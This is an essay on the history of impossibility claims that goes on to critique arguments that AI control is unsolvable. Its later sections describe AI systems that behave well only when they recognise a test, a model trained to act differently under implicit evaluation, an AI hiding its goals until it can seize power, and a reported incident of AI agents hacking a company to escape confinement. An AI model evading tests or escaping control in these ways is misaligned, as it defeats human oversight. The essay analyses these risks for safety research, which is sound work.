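To square a circle is to construct a square with the same area as the circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. MacTutor's *Squaring the circle* describes how Greek mathematicians did this with spirals and other special curves, but nobody managed it with the permitted tools. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, quotes a remark from the 1701 memoirs of the Academy of Sciences in Paris that geometers would long ago have agreed the task was impossible if they were content with strong likelihood rather than proof.

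On 3 May 1775 the Academy voted to stop examining attempts. It had received more than three hundred since 1686. The one that finally prompted the vote came from a Monsieur de la Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, who took the square root of a quantity to be an eighth of it and concluded that π is 256/81, or about 3.1605. A rule in an Egyptian papyrus of about 1650 BC implies the same value. Archimedes had proved that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, so the academicians could reject la Frainaye's value without knowing whether anyone could square the circle.

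Only one of the Academy's four published reasons for its decision was mathematical. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had argued that no general rule squares every sector (pie-shaped slice) of a circle, and the Academy assumed that the whole circle couldn't be squared either. This doesn't follow, because the whole circle might have been an exception. Hippocrates of Chios had squared certain crescents, although no compass-and-straightedge method squares every crescent. Lützen attributes the seventeenth-century disputes over such arguments partly to imprecise statements of the results.

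The other reasons were practical. Seventy years of corrections had persuaded hardly anyone, there was a popular rumor of a large reward for a solution, and some enthusiasts had harmed their families. Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, had staked nearly three thousand gold louis on his solution being correct. An academician found the mistake, and a court made Mathulon pay.

These reasons justify not reading the next submission, since being very unlikely to be right is enough to rule it out, but they are weak evidence that no solution exists. Three hundred failures by people who mostly lacked the necessary mathematics are little more evidence than one. The better evidence was that excellent mathematicians, who could have recognized a correct construction, had worked on the problem since antiquity with ever stronger methods. Even so, mathematicians disagreed about the answer. According to MacTutor,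 Gregory tried to prove that π is not algebraic, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. His proof was wrong, and Christiaan Huygens believed that π is algebraic.

Gregory had the right idea. Starting from a length of 1, a compass and straightedge can produce only lengths obtained by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots, and all such numbers are algebraic. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so a square of equal area has sides of √π. If √π were algebraic, π would be too. Johann Heinrich Lambert proved in the 1760s that π is irrational, but that wasn't enough, because √2 is also irrational and can be constructed as the diagonal of a square with sides of 1. In 1882, 107 years after the Academy's vote, Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic, so the square cannot be constructed.

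The Academy had also refused to look at any more trisections of the angle or perpetual motion machines. Wantzel's 1837 theorem showed that the Academy was right about trisection. No mathematician could do the same for perpetual motion, because whether a machine can run forever depends on the laws of physics.

### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would keep doing work without using anything up. An old engineering text on Today in Science History reports that the search for one "does not afford a single instance of ascertained success". That record covers only the machines people tried, so it doesn't show that a cleverer inventor would also fail.

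Physicists have a better argument for their claims of impossibility. Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, recalls that the mathematician Edmund Whittaker used the term "postulates of impotence" for principles on which a particular thing can't be done, however anyone tries. Whittaker pointed out that no finite number of experiments directly yields such a postulate. But he thought that all of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, could be regarded as deductions from such postulates, and physicists can test deductions.

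The physicist Mach describes an early example in *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy*, from a 1605 book by Simon Stevin. Stevin imagined a closed chain of fourteen equal balls hanging over a triangular block, one of whose slopes is twice as long as the other. Four balls lie on the long slope, two on the short slope, and eight hang underneath. If the chain began to slide, each ball would soon take the place of the next and everything would look as it did at the start, so the chain would have to slide forever. Stevin considered this absurd and concluded that the chain stays still. Since the eight hanging balls pull equally on both sides, the four on the long slope must balance the two on the short one.

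In general, weights on two slopes balance when they are proportional to the slopes' lengths. Anyone with a pulley and some weights can check this, and a different result would have cast doubt on the premise that perpetual motion is impossible.

The law of conservation of energy, which several scientists proposed in the 1840s, made far more tests of perpetual motion possible. Work can produce heat, electricity or chemical change, and on Mach's account, reversing the change gives back exactly the work it took. If a reversal gave back more, an engineer could run the two processes in a loop and gain work on every round. So each careful measurement of the work that goes into a change and the work that comes out also tests whether perpetual motion is possible, even if the experimenter has never considered the question. Because these measurements cover the materials and processes that any future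 machine would have to use, the tested theory can support a claim about machines nobody has designed.

It still isn't a proof. Huygens called perpetual motion impossible "by mechanical means", and Mach wondered whether this left room for some other kind. Mach also warned that a theory's success can lead people to overlook facts in areas where it doesn't apply, as happened with Joseph Black's theory of heat. Good physicists have therefore looked for loopholes. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that opens and shuts a door between two halves of a box, letting fast molecules collect on one side, so that heat flows from cold to hot without work. Crease credits the discussion that followed with clarifying the theory. The usual modern answer, due to Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, is that the demon must eventually erase its records of the molecules, and the heat from erasing them offsets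 the effect of the sorting.

### Flight and quantum error correction

Simon Newcomb, a famous American astronomer, questioned whether powered flight was feasible in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. He argued that if you double every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so a design that works for a model may not lift a person. He also couldn't see how a machine that needed speed to stay in the air would ever stop safely. Newcomb doubted that anyone could fly with the materials and sources of power then known, but he did not claim that flight broke any law of nature, and he allowed that the twentieth century might discover new means of flying.

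The Wright brothers flew a powered airplane made of wood, cloth and wire on 17 December 1903, using a gasoline engine. Newcomb was right about how area and weight grow with size, but he compared exact scale copies flying at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can carry its eightfold weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Designers could also save weight by changing the structure. Newcomb treated real difficulties for some designs as difficulties for all, even though better evidence was already available. Otto Lilienthal had made around two thousand glides in the 1890s, and the Wrights had made hundreds in 1902.

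The doubts about quantum computers in the 1990s were better founded. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which heat and stray radiation easily corrupt. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing it as 000 or 111, so that if one digit flips, the majority still gives the original value. But the no-cloning theorem, which physicists proved in 1982, rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to see whether it has changed usually destroys the state. Landauer suggested that papers on quantum computing should carry a warning that the scheme "probably will not work".

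In 1995 Peter Shor published a code that corrects errors in a qubit without copying its state or finding out what it is. The state of a qubit has the form a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are the numbers to protect. One part of Shor's code turns this into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, which spreads the state over three qubits. If the middle qubit flips, the result is a|010⟩ + b|101⟩, where the middle digit differs from its neighbors in both terms. A measurement can detect this disagreement and show which qubit to flip back, while revealing nothing about a or b. If the qubit has flipped only partly, the measurement forces it into either a complete flip or none. Shor used the same idea for another type of error, which brought the total to nine qubits.

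The no-cloning theorem is still true, but the doubters wrongly assumed that protecting a state requires copying it, because copying was the only method they knew. Shor's code left open whether correction could work when the operations that correct errors introduce errors of their own. By 1997 several groups had proved that it could in principle, provided that the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold and that errors in different places are largely independent. Nobody had hardware good enough to show the benefit until 2024, when Google demonstrated on a chip that making such a code larger made it more reliable.

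### A theorem and a guess in one book

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a proof and a guess about neural networks. A perceptron, in its simplest form, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved exact limits on what perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights can compute.

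The smallest example has two switches, each counting as 1 when on and 0 when off. The perceptron should output "yes" when exactly one switch is on. The weights are v and w, and the threshold is t. With one switch on, the total is v or w, so both must be greater than t. With both off, the total is 0 and the output should be "no", so t is at least 0. But v + w is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both switches are on. No training method can find weights that work, because none exist.

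Adding a layer solves this problem. One unit detects whether at least one switch is on, another detects whether both are, and an output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody then had a good general method for training networks with several layers. They judged that extending perceptrons this way would prove "sterile", and they invited researchers to confirm or reject this view.

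Researchers rejected the guess in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* that extending perceptrons to several layers would be fruitless. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, an efficient method for training networks with several layers, and today's leading AI systems are networks with many layers. All of Minsky and Papert's theorems remain true, but anyone who had cited the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end had treated the guess as if it had been proved too.

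### Expectations overturned in 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, many of them about how fast a computer can perform a given task. In several cases the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method of multiplying two n-digit whole numbers could do substantially better than the school method, which takes about n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method, which replaces four multiplications with three and repeats this step on ever smaller pieces of the numbers. Scientific American calculates that for two 1,000-digit numbers, this reduces the number of single-digit multiplications from a million to fewer than 57,000.

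In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured a new limit of about n log n steps for multiplying two n-digit numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven later found a method that reached it, and a mathematician told Communications of the ACM that the field had arrived at "what people believe is the truth". But nobody had proved that a faster method was impossible.

An OpenAI model found an algorithm that takes fewer than n log n steps. It takes about n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε was 2^−182 in the first version. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarked that most of the other astonishing results in the same release "were at least supposed to be true". The new algorithm builds directly on the one that had seemed to be the best possible. It has no practical use because, ignoring constant factors, it halves the number of steps only once numbers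 have about 2^(2^(2^182)) binary digits. Harvey still considers it an enormous theoretical advance, since it beats n log n by far more than his own algorithm had beaten the previous record.

The opposite happened with multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached about n^2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected to find methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this, and says he was sceptical because he had seen no strong argument for it.

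OpenAI's model found a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Three mathematicians then showed that this kind of argument can't give a lower exponent. Maier rightly calls that a barrier for one method, since a different kind of algorithm might have done better. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 2.25. Any algorithm built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions to multiply two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, although the answer has only 100 million entries. The exponent's steady fall from 3 to 2.371 had encouraged people to expect 2, but it would have fallen in the same way if the limit were 2.25.

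Aaronson was less surprised by the exponent than by the existence of a proof. He had thought that proving any exponent above 2 would not be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Experts can therefore misjudge how hard a question is to settle, as well as its answer.

Other expectations turned out to be correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists a proof that a computer with very little memory gains essentially nothing from using random numbers, which hardly anyone had doubted. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes a proof that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage on a certain class of problems about random data, as most researchers had thought. The results include examples of all four combinations:

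| | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Experts expected it to be possible | Doing without random numbers when memory is very limited | Multiplying matrices in close to n² steps |
| Experts expected it to be impossible | Multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps | A dramatic quantum advantage on certain problems about random data |

Counting the examples in each box would give a misleading estimate of how reliable experts are, because Aaronson chose the results that interested him most, and surprises are interesting. Early results may also include too many broken limits, because one algorithm is enough to refute a supposed speed limit, whereas confirming a limit takes longer. For example, Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that in October an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for refuting two speed limits that people had believed in for half a century.

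### Which claims people remember

The historical cases have the same weakness, because experts' mistakes make better stories than their correct claims. Suppose experts have called a thousand things impossible and were right about 900 of them. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 wrong claims became famous, but only 20 of the 900 correct ones did. Someone who knows only the famous cases will think experts are wrong about 71% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. People who defend their own projects by listing experts who were wrong, such as Newcomb, are using this kind of skewed sample.

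Wrong claims of impossibility are easier to identify than correct ones. A single flight refuted the view that nobody could fly with the means available in 1903. A correct claim stays open until someone proves it, as the impossibility of squaring the circle did until 1882, so people who look for examples of good judgment among settled cases will miss the correct claims that are still unproved.

Other kinds of selection make problems seem more solvable than they are. Engineers study bridges that stand up and machines that work, and seldom hear about abandoned projects. Selection also weakens the argument, sometimes made by pessimists, that a problem as demanding as alignment is probably impossible because most random combinations of requirements would be impossible to meet. Nobody chose the requirements for alignment at random. The same argument would have counted against quantum error correction,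 which proved possible even though it had to protect a state without copying or reading it.

Unusually, we know roughly how many problems OpenAI's model attempted for its October release. Aaronson puts the number at about 4,000, of which it solved around 10%, typically after a single attempt of about three hours. This is a far better record than a collection of anecdotes because it includes the failures. But it only shows how often one model could settle a question in that time, not how many of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems have the answer people hope for. All the problems were also in mathematics.

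Even with a complete record of past claims, it would be unclear which cases to compare with alignment. The record might look encouraging if alignment is like building machines that experts doubted anyone could build, but if it is like giving perfect guarantees about arbitrary programs, theorems already rule it out. The right comparison depends partly on the version of the problem. Yudkowsky's lenient test is more like an engineering target, while Yampolskiy's requirement of no failures at all is more like a mathematical guarantee, so a base rate for one would be of little use for the other.

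### Where alignment differs

The geometers of 1701 knew exactly what they wanted to construct and which tools they could use, whereas alignment has no comparably precise goal or set of permitted tools. Aaronson, describing the course on alignment theory that he began teaching in 2026, says the field has no textbook, no accepted core of substantial theorems and "no real body of mathematical theory at all". The opinions of people who work on alignment are still evidence, but they are weaker evidence than a consensus among geometers who had a mature theory to reason with.

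Yampolskiy has compared permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, but the comparison is poor because physicists reject such machines based on laws they have tested in many other ways. No comparable theory of AI predicts measurable facts about existing systems, has survived attempts to refute it, and also implies that people will lose control of more capable systems.

Flight is a more hopeful comparison, since Newcomb's doubts, like many doubts about alignment, were about what people could do with the means they had. But the Wrights could crash a glider, repair it and try again. Alignment researchers can do the same with today's models, while some failures of a superintelligence might allow no second attempt. Tests may also be less reliable for AI than they were for flying machines, because an AI that recognizes a test might behave well only until the test is over.

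Quantum error correction is probably the most useful comparison for anyone who believes they have found a fundamental obstacle. The no-cloning theorem was a real obstacle, but Shor found a method that it didn't cover. Alignment researchers can likewise look for designs that a theorem about safety checkers doesn't cover, such as systems built only from parts that someone can verify. But the guarantee for quantum computers assumes that errors in different places are largely independent. A capable AI with goals of its own might look for whatever combination of failures its safeguards can't correct, so a method that tolerates random errors would need a separate argument that it also tolerates deliberate ones.

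## Arguments that AI control is unsolvable

Some researchers argue that nobody will ever solve the control problem. Their conclusions differ more than the titles of their papers suggest. A claim that no safe design exists is much stronger than a claim that nobody could recognize one, and both are stronger than a claim that no guarantee covers every situation.

### Yampolskiy's attempt at a proof

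Roman Yampolskiy has made the best-known case. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of his 2020 paper, he repeats Yudkowsky's two meanings of "impossible" and says he is aiming for the first, a mathematical proof of impossibility. His central argument divides control into four types, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

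| Type of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | No system can obey a paradoxical order, and obeying some other orders is dangerous |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place | A compromise that guarantees neither safety nor control |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop | Another such compromise |
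| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do the passenger good | The AI is in control, and its values differ from ours |

He concludes that no type of control can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty.

The part that looks most like a proof is about explicit control. Suppose someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, and disobeying would carry out the order. Yampolskiy compares this to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

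The order "disobey" does prove that no system can obey every order that can be put into words, but the proof doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. A soldier or a voice-controlled lamp can't obey that order either, and this doesn't make the lamp uncontrollable. The lamp's designer gives it a short list of commands that doesn't include "disobey". A superintelligence could likewise reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another. The person giving the order would lose nothing, because they had no action in mind.

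Yampolskiy argues against delegated control, first by criticizing Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He objects that these improved people "would not be us", so an AI that served them might conflict with people alive today. This is a reasonable worry, but it applies to only one proposal. He then argues more generally that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This doesn't follow. A doctor who wants her patient to get well, as the patient does, is still useful because she knows which drug works.

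Yampolskiy gives no separate proof against implicit or aligned control. He treats them as intermediates between the two extremes and infers that they must trade safety against control. But problems at both ends of a range don't imply problems in the middle. Designers would look for a solution in this middle range, so a proof of impossibility has to cover it. Yampolskiy even allows that a system at some point of balance could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".

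He also poses a dilemma. If people control the AI, some of them will give it malicious orders, but if the AI can overrule them, they are not in control. This treats control as all or nothing, whereas a car with a speed limiter overrides its driver only on speed. That driver is still in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because she can choose a destination and reliably reach it.

Finally, Yampolskiy reproduces another writer's "theorem" that nobody can keep every advanced AI in the world under control. The argument is that even if developers proved a program safe, someone could copy it, strip out the safety features and spread the result too widely for anyone to recall it. This could easily happen, and it is a good reason to doubt that one safe AI would end the danger. But the argument assumes that nobody can prevent the copying. It also assumes that a provably safe program exists,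 so it can't show that such a program is impossible.

### Theorems from other fields

Much of the paper collects impossibility results from other fields. If controlling AI requires solving some other problem, and that problem is unsolvable, then controlling AI is impossible. This reasoning is valid, but it is hard to show that control requires solving the other problem in its unsolvable form.

One of his examples, taken from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), shows the difficulty. A thermostat that responds only to error, the difference between the actual temperature and the desired one, can't work perfectly. If it did, the error would always be zero, and the thermostat would have no information about the cold weather it is supposed to counteract. This reasoning is correct and applies to any regulator that responds only to error.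 But it doesn't limit how small the error can be, so such thermostats still keep millions of homes comfortable.

Yampolskiy puts more weight on two related results. According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to counter the disturbances it faces. Roger Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it. But a regulator only has to model what matters for its goal. A thermostat can handle many kinds of weather with two responses, on and off, because it only has to detect whether the room is too cold. There may be no comparably simple signal that a superintelligence is about to do harm, but neither theorem shows whether one exists.

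His proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable has a similar gap. He argues that if a person could accurately predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This argument rules out predicting every decision, but safety may need only some predictions. A beginner can't foresee the moves of a champion chess program, but can be sure that it will make legal moves and win.

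He gave a better reason for concern in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (September 2026). The developers of a flight-booking tool can list mistakes to test for, such as booking a departure after the date the traveler has to arrive. If a system invents new physics, nobody knows what to put on the list. That is a serious obstacle to testing, but the lack of a known method doesn't prove that none exists.

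He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent, so people would need one controlled superintelligence before they could build another. This relies on the premise that a less intelligent agent can't indefinitely control a more intelligent one, which he supports by saying that there seems to be no evidence to the contrary. But nobody has ever had a superintelligence to control, so we would have no direct evidence either way.

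### A machine that never slips

Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which never makes a mistake no matter how capable it becomes, what it learns or who attacks it. He had already made the comparison with perpetual motion on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), where he added that with superintelligence "we don't get a second chance".

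Some arithmetic supports this comparison, although no tested law does, as the previous section explained. If the risk of a fatal failure is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and five centuries below 1%. If r stays the same, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, however small r is.

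The risk might not stay the same. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%, so there is at least a 98% chance that the failure never happens. The argument depends on whether people, or the AI systems helping them, could reduce the risk quickly enough. Yampolskiy doubts this because the system would keep learning, modify itself and face hackers. These reasons are evidence about how the risk might change, and reasonable people can weigh them differently.

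The argument also requires that a single failure be fatal. Yampolskiy states a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", that every security system eventually fails, and advises anyone whose system hasn't failed to "just wait longer". No observation could refute this thesis. It also makes no distinction between minor failures, such as a leaked password, and the end of humanity.

The paper concludes that a safe design for superintelligence is not just hard to find: "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist." It then makes a weaker claim, that advanced systems can never be fully controllable but people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. Its arguments come much closer to supporting this weaker claim. One reader replied online that the kinds of control the paper describes might well be impossible, but that people could still build AI that makes the future much better than it would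 otherwise be.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that researchers assume the control problem is solvable although nobody has proved that it is. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they spend resources on it. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible, and ideally wants them to produce a working method. In 2026 he still knew of no prototype, paper or patent that claimed to offer a way to control superintelligence. He said people had only guardrails that block particular words and topics.

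A burden of proof can be a good rule for making decisions, but it only determines who has to provide the evidence. An engineer who wants to open a bridge should have to show that it will hold. If the engineer provides no evidence, the bridge should stay closed, but we haven't learned that it would collapse. Similarly, Yampolskiy's search for prototypes and patents supports the claim that no solution is known. It supports the claim that a solution is impossible only to the extent that people would probably have found one by now if one existed.

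He also writes that the only way to disprove his findings is to prove mathematically that safe AI is at least theoretically possible. An easier way to answer a claimed proof is to find a step that doesn't follow, which would leave open whether safe AI is possible.

Yampolskiy says that some people reply to him that everyone already knows no software is perfectly safe, while others say they will use AI to work out how to make AI safe when the time comes. He told the podcast that there is no real counterargument so far. But people who knowingly use imperfect software are disputing his requirement of perfect safety, because they think a small enough risk is acceptable. Those who plan to rely on future AI only hope to find a method, so their reply doesn't show that control is possible.

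He also said that a recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI will escape from any confinement. The incident is good evidence that this particular confinement was inadequate, but weak evidence that every possible confinement would fail, because we should expect some early attempts to fail even if better ones would work.

The show notes for *Don't Build Gods*, on the podcast The Great Simplification, mention his estimate that AI has a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction and describe it as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast". If so, the estimate isn't independent evidence for his view, and anyone who finds a gap in the argument for impossibility has no reason to adopt it.

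### Machinery with needs of its own

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, has an argument that would apply even to AI that started out with friendly values. Remmelt Ellen has explained it at length to other AI safety researchers. It is about what they call self-sufficient learning machinery: a network of mines, factories, robots and computers that keeps learning and replaces all its own parts without human help. The argument runs roughly as follows:

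1. Parts wear out and the machinery keeps learning, so its hardware and code change over time.
2. Parts and code have countless side effects on their surroundings. Some of these effects happen to help the same kinds of parts last longer or spread, and those kinds become more common. Nobody has to intend this, just as no dinosaur intended its feathers to be useful for flight.
3. Machinery does well in conditions that kill people. Making chips involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, chips run best in the cold, and they need neither oxygen nor water.
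4. A control system has to detect effects, model them, predict where they will lead, compare this with its goals and make corrections. It misses something at every stage, so it can control only a tiny share of the effects, while selection can act on any of them.
5. Selection therefore gradually changes the planet to suit the machinery, whatever controls people build in, and humanity dies out. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

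Ellen and Landry present extinction as a necessary outcome, so they are claiming impossibility in the strict sense. The machinery would plausibly change and have physical needs different from ours. The difficult step is showing that the limits of control make extinction certain.

No control system can track every side effect, but it may only need to correct harmful ones once they become noticeable, as a gardener keeps a path clear by pulling weeds without following every seed. Poisonous air or a rapidly heating planet, for example, would be easy to notice. Ellen thinks temperature is a misleading example because people depend on countless other conditions, many of them harder to monitor. He adds that if a system removes every harmful variant it detects, the undetected ones will be left to spread. This is a good point, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in a similar way. Still,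 anything that threatens all of humanity must eventually have large effects. Whether anyone could detect and reverse them in time depends on details that the argument leaves out.

**Error correction.** One critic suggested that a well-designed AI could copy itself with so many checks that practically no copy would ever be corrupted, even by the end of the universe. The arithmetic supports this for simple copying. In the three-copy majority vote from the previous section, if each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the vote will be wrong only about three times in a million, and more copies reduce this further. Accurate copying would also leave little for selection to act on, because selection requires differences that are passed on. For example, when a factory replaces a bent bolt, it makes the new one from the stored design, so the bend isn't passed on.

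Ellen answers that accurate copying doesn't make the copied code safe. The machinery has to learn, so its code will change even if every copy is perfect. It also gets harder to say what counts as an error. A flipped bit is easy to define, a computer virus is harder, and a dangerous tendency somewhere in a neural network is harder still.

He is right that error correction of this kind would not be enough. The critic's objection requires some part of the machinery, such as its goals, to stay fixed and keep the learning parts under control. Whether it could depends on how fast dangerous changes arise and how fast the machinery can remove them. Quantum error correction, likewise, works only below a certain error rate. To prove that control must fail, Ellen and Landry would have to show that dangerous changes will always arise faster than any possible system could correct them. Ellen's account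 includes no estimate of either rate.

**Whether extinction follows.** Another critic accepted that physical needs would create some pressure, but saw no reason why it must outweigh every opposing pressure. The critic argued that the machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that an intelligent society can restrain itself for a very long time, as India's Hindu majority has by not using cattle for meat. Ellen replied that people and machines, unlike people and cows, need different surroundings. Any machines that stayed on Earth would also multiply there after others had left, so nearly all machines would have to show restraint.

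Those replies show that the analogies are imperfect, but an imperfect analogy can still challenge a claim of necessity. The critic thought that some intelligent systems in some worlds could manage their own evolution and others could not. Ruling this out requires a derivation. When another reader complained that Ellen had asserted without proof that evolution would overwhelm all control, Ellen repeated that selection acts on far more effects than any controller can, and asked opponents to show that the evolutionary forces are simple enough to model. Someone who hopes to build such machinery should have to show that. But Ellen also has to prove his claim that control will necessarily fail, and his main account omits the formal reasoning for brevity.

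As it stands, the argument is evidence that friendly initial values might not be enough over centuries, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. It covers only machinery that no longer needs people, so it doesn't show that people would lose control of an AI whose power stations and chip factories still depend on human workers.

### What finite tests leave undecided

Even if a safe AI is possible, people might not be able to tell that they have one. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that AI safety researchers are "attempting the impossible".

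He starts from the fact that a language model can meet a practically unlimited number of situations. There are then infinitely many rules it might have learned for responding to them, and researchers can test it in only a few situations. For example, it might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Everything researchers could have observed before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but a later one would work just as well.

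Arvan is right that finite observations can't logically prove how a system will behave in every future situation. Test results alone therefore can't prove that a model will always be truthful. But this doesn't make alignment impossible, since one of the two models in his own example is truthful forever.

Arvan extends the argument to research on the inner workings of models, saying that such evidence also comes from a tiny share of the possible scenarios. But the evidence isn't always so limited, since Agarwal, in an experiment with a small network, used its parameters to prove something about infinitely many inputs at once. Nobody knows how to do the same for the honesty of a large language model, but Arvan's argument doesn't show that it's impossible.

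The same argument applies to accountants and bridges. Every honest accountant's record fits the rule "honest until next January", and every standing bridge fits "stands until next January". The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, but these emeralds also fit the rule that emeralds are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. If this were enough to make AI alignment hopeless, relying on accountants, bridges or the color of emeralds would be just as hopeless.

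Arvan accepts part of the comparison, concluding that we can adequately align AI only as we do people, through police, the military and social incentives. But our evidence that policing works is a finite record of cases, which also fits the rule that policing works until next January and then stops. If finite evidence can't justify any trust in a model, it can't justify trust in his remedy either.

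In practice, people consider some explanations more likely than others before they see the test results. Suppose developers train 100 systems, and 60 misbehave openly and fail the tests. If 39 of the other 40 are honest and one is waiting for its chance, a system that passes is 97.5% likely to be honest. If 20 are honest and 20 are waiting, the probability is only 50%. The test results are the same in both cases, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them, so we need to know how often training produces systems that wait. Arvan gives a reason to worry about this, which is that hiding a bad goal is often the best way to achieve it. That is evidence about how likely the danger is, which the proof doesn't provide.

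**Tests that a system can recognize.** A bridge doesn't hold up better because an inspector is watching, but an AI model might behave better during a test. This is the subject of a theorem by Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. He makes three assumptions:

- The testers observe the system in only finitely many interactions.
- Systems can respond to clues about whether they are being tested.
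- Two possible systems behave identically in all the test interactions and differently elsewhere.

At each step of the test, the two systems are equally likely to give any particular reply. They are therefore equally likely to produce any particular set of results, so no rule for judging those results can tell the systems apart better than chance.

The conclusion isn't surprising, since the theorem assumes that two such systems exist. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional and "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and he thinks tests are still useful for finding faults. He adds to the general problem of induction by explaining why more tests may not help.

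He gives the example of an agent crossing a grid that contains lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails. In real use, the guardrails are there only half the time. A robust agent always avoids the lava, while another agent takes the safe path if it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. Both would pass all 1,000 tests and a million more like them, but a few tests without guardrails would expose the agent that takes shortcuts. The theorem is about what one set of tests can establish, but testers who suspect which clue matters can change the tests.

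Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't measure how often they arise unintentionally.

He also derives a limit on how different behavior in tests and in real use can be:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of behavior in tests and its probability in use. I is how much information, in nats, the system's observations give it about whether it is being tested or used (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the probabilities can differ by up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If nothing distinguishes tests from use, I is zero and the system has to behave the same way in both. Testers can therefore make their results more trustworthy by making tests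 harder to recognize.

This limit applies to behavior on average, which may not be enough. Suppose a real chance to seize power arises in one of every million conversations and never in a test. Average behavior might differ by only one part in a million, but that one conversation could be catastrophic. As Arvan points out, no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, and nobody could safely run a test that would.

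People have the same problem with each other, since an employee who would steal may wait until nobody is watching. Yampolskiy made this comparison in his 2026 interview, saying that morals, ethics and lie detectors have never produced a safe human. But he added that people are roughly equal in power, so a group can usually restrain one person who turns out to be dangerous. If testing failed to reveal that a superintelligence was dangerous, the mistake could be far harder to correct.

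### No guarantee in open-ended use

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) defends a more modest claim than the title suggests. Großmann accepts that developers may be able to solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, for instance by limiting an agent to a list of approved actions. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, where the users and situations aren't fixed in advance.

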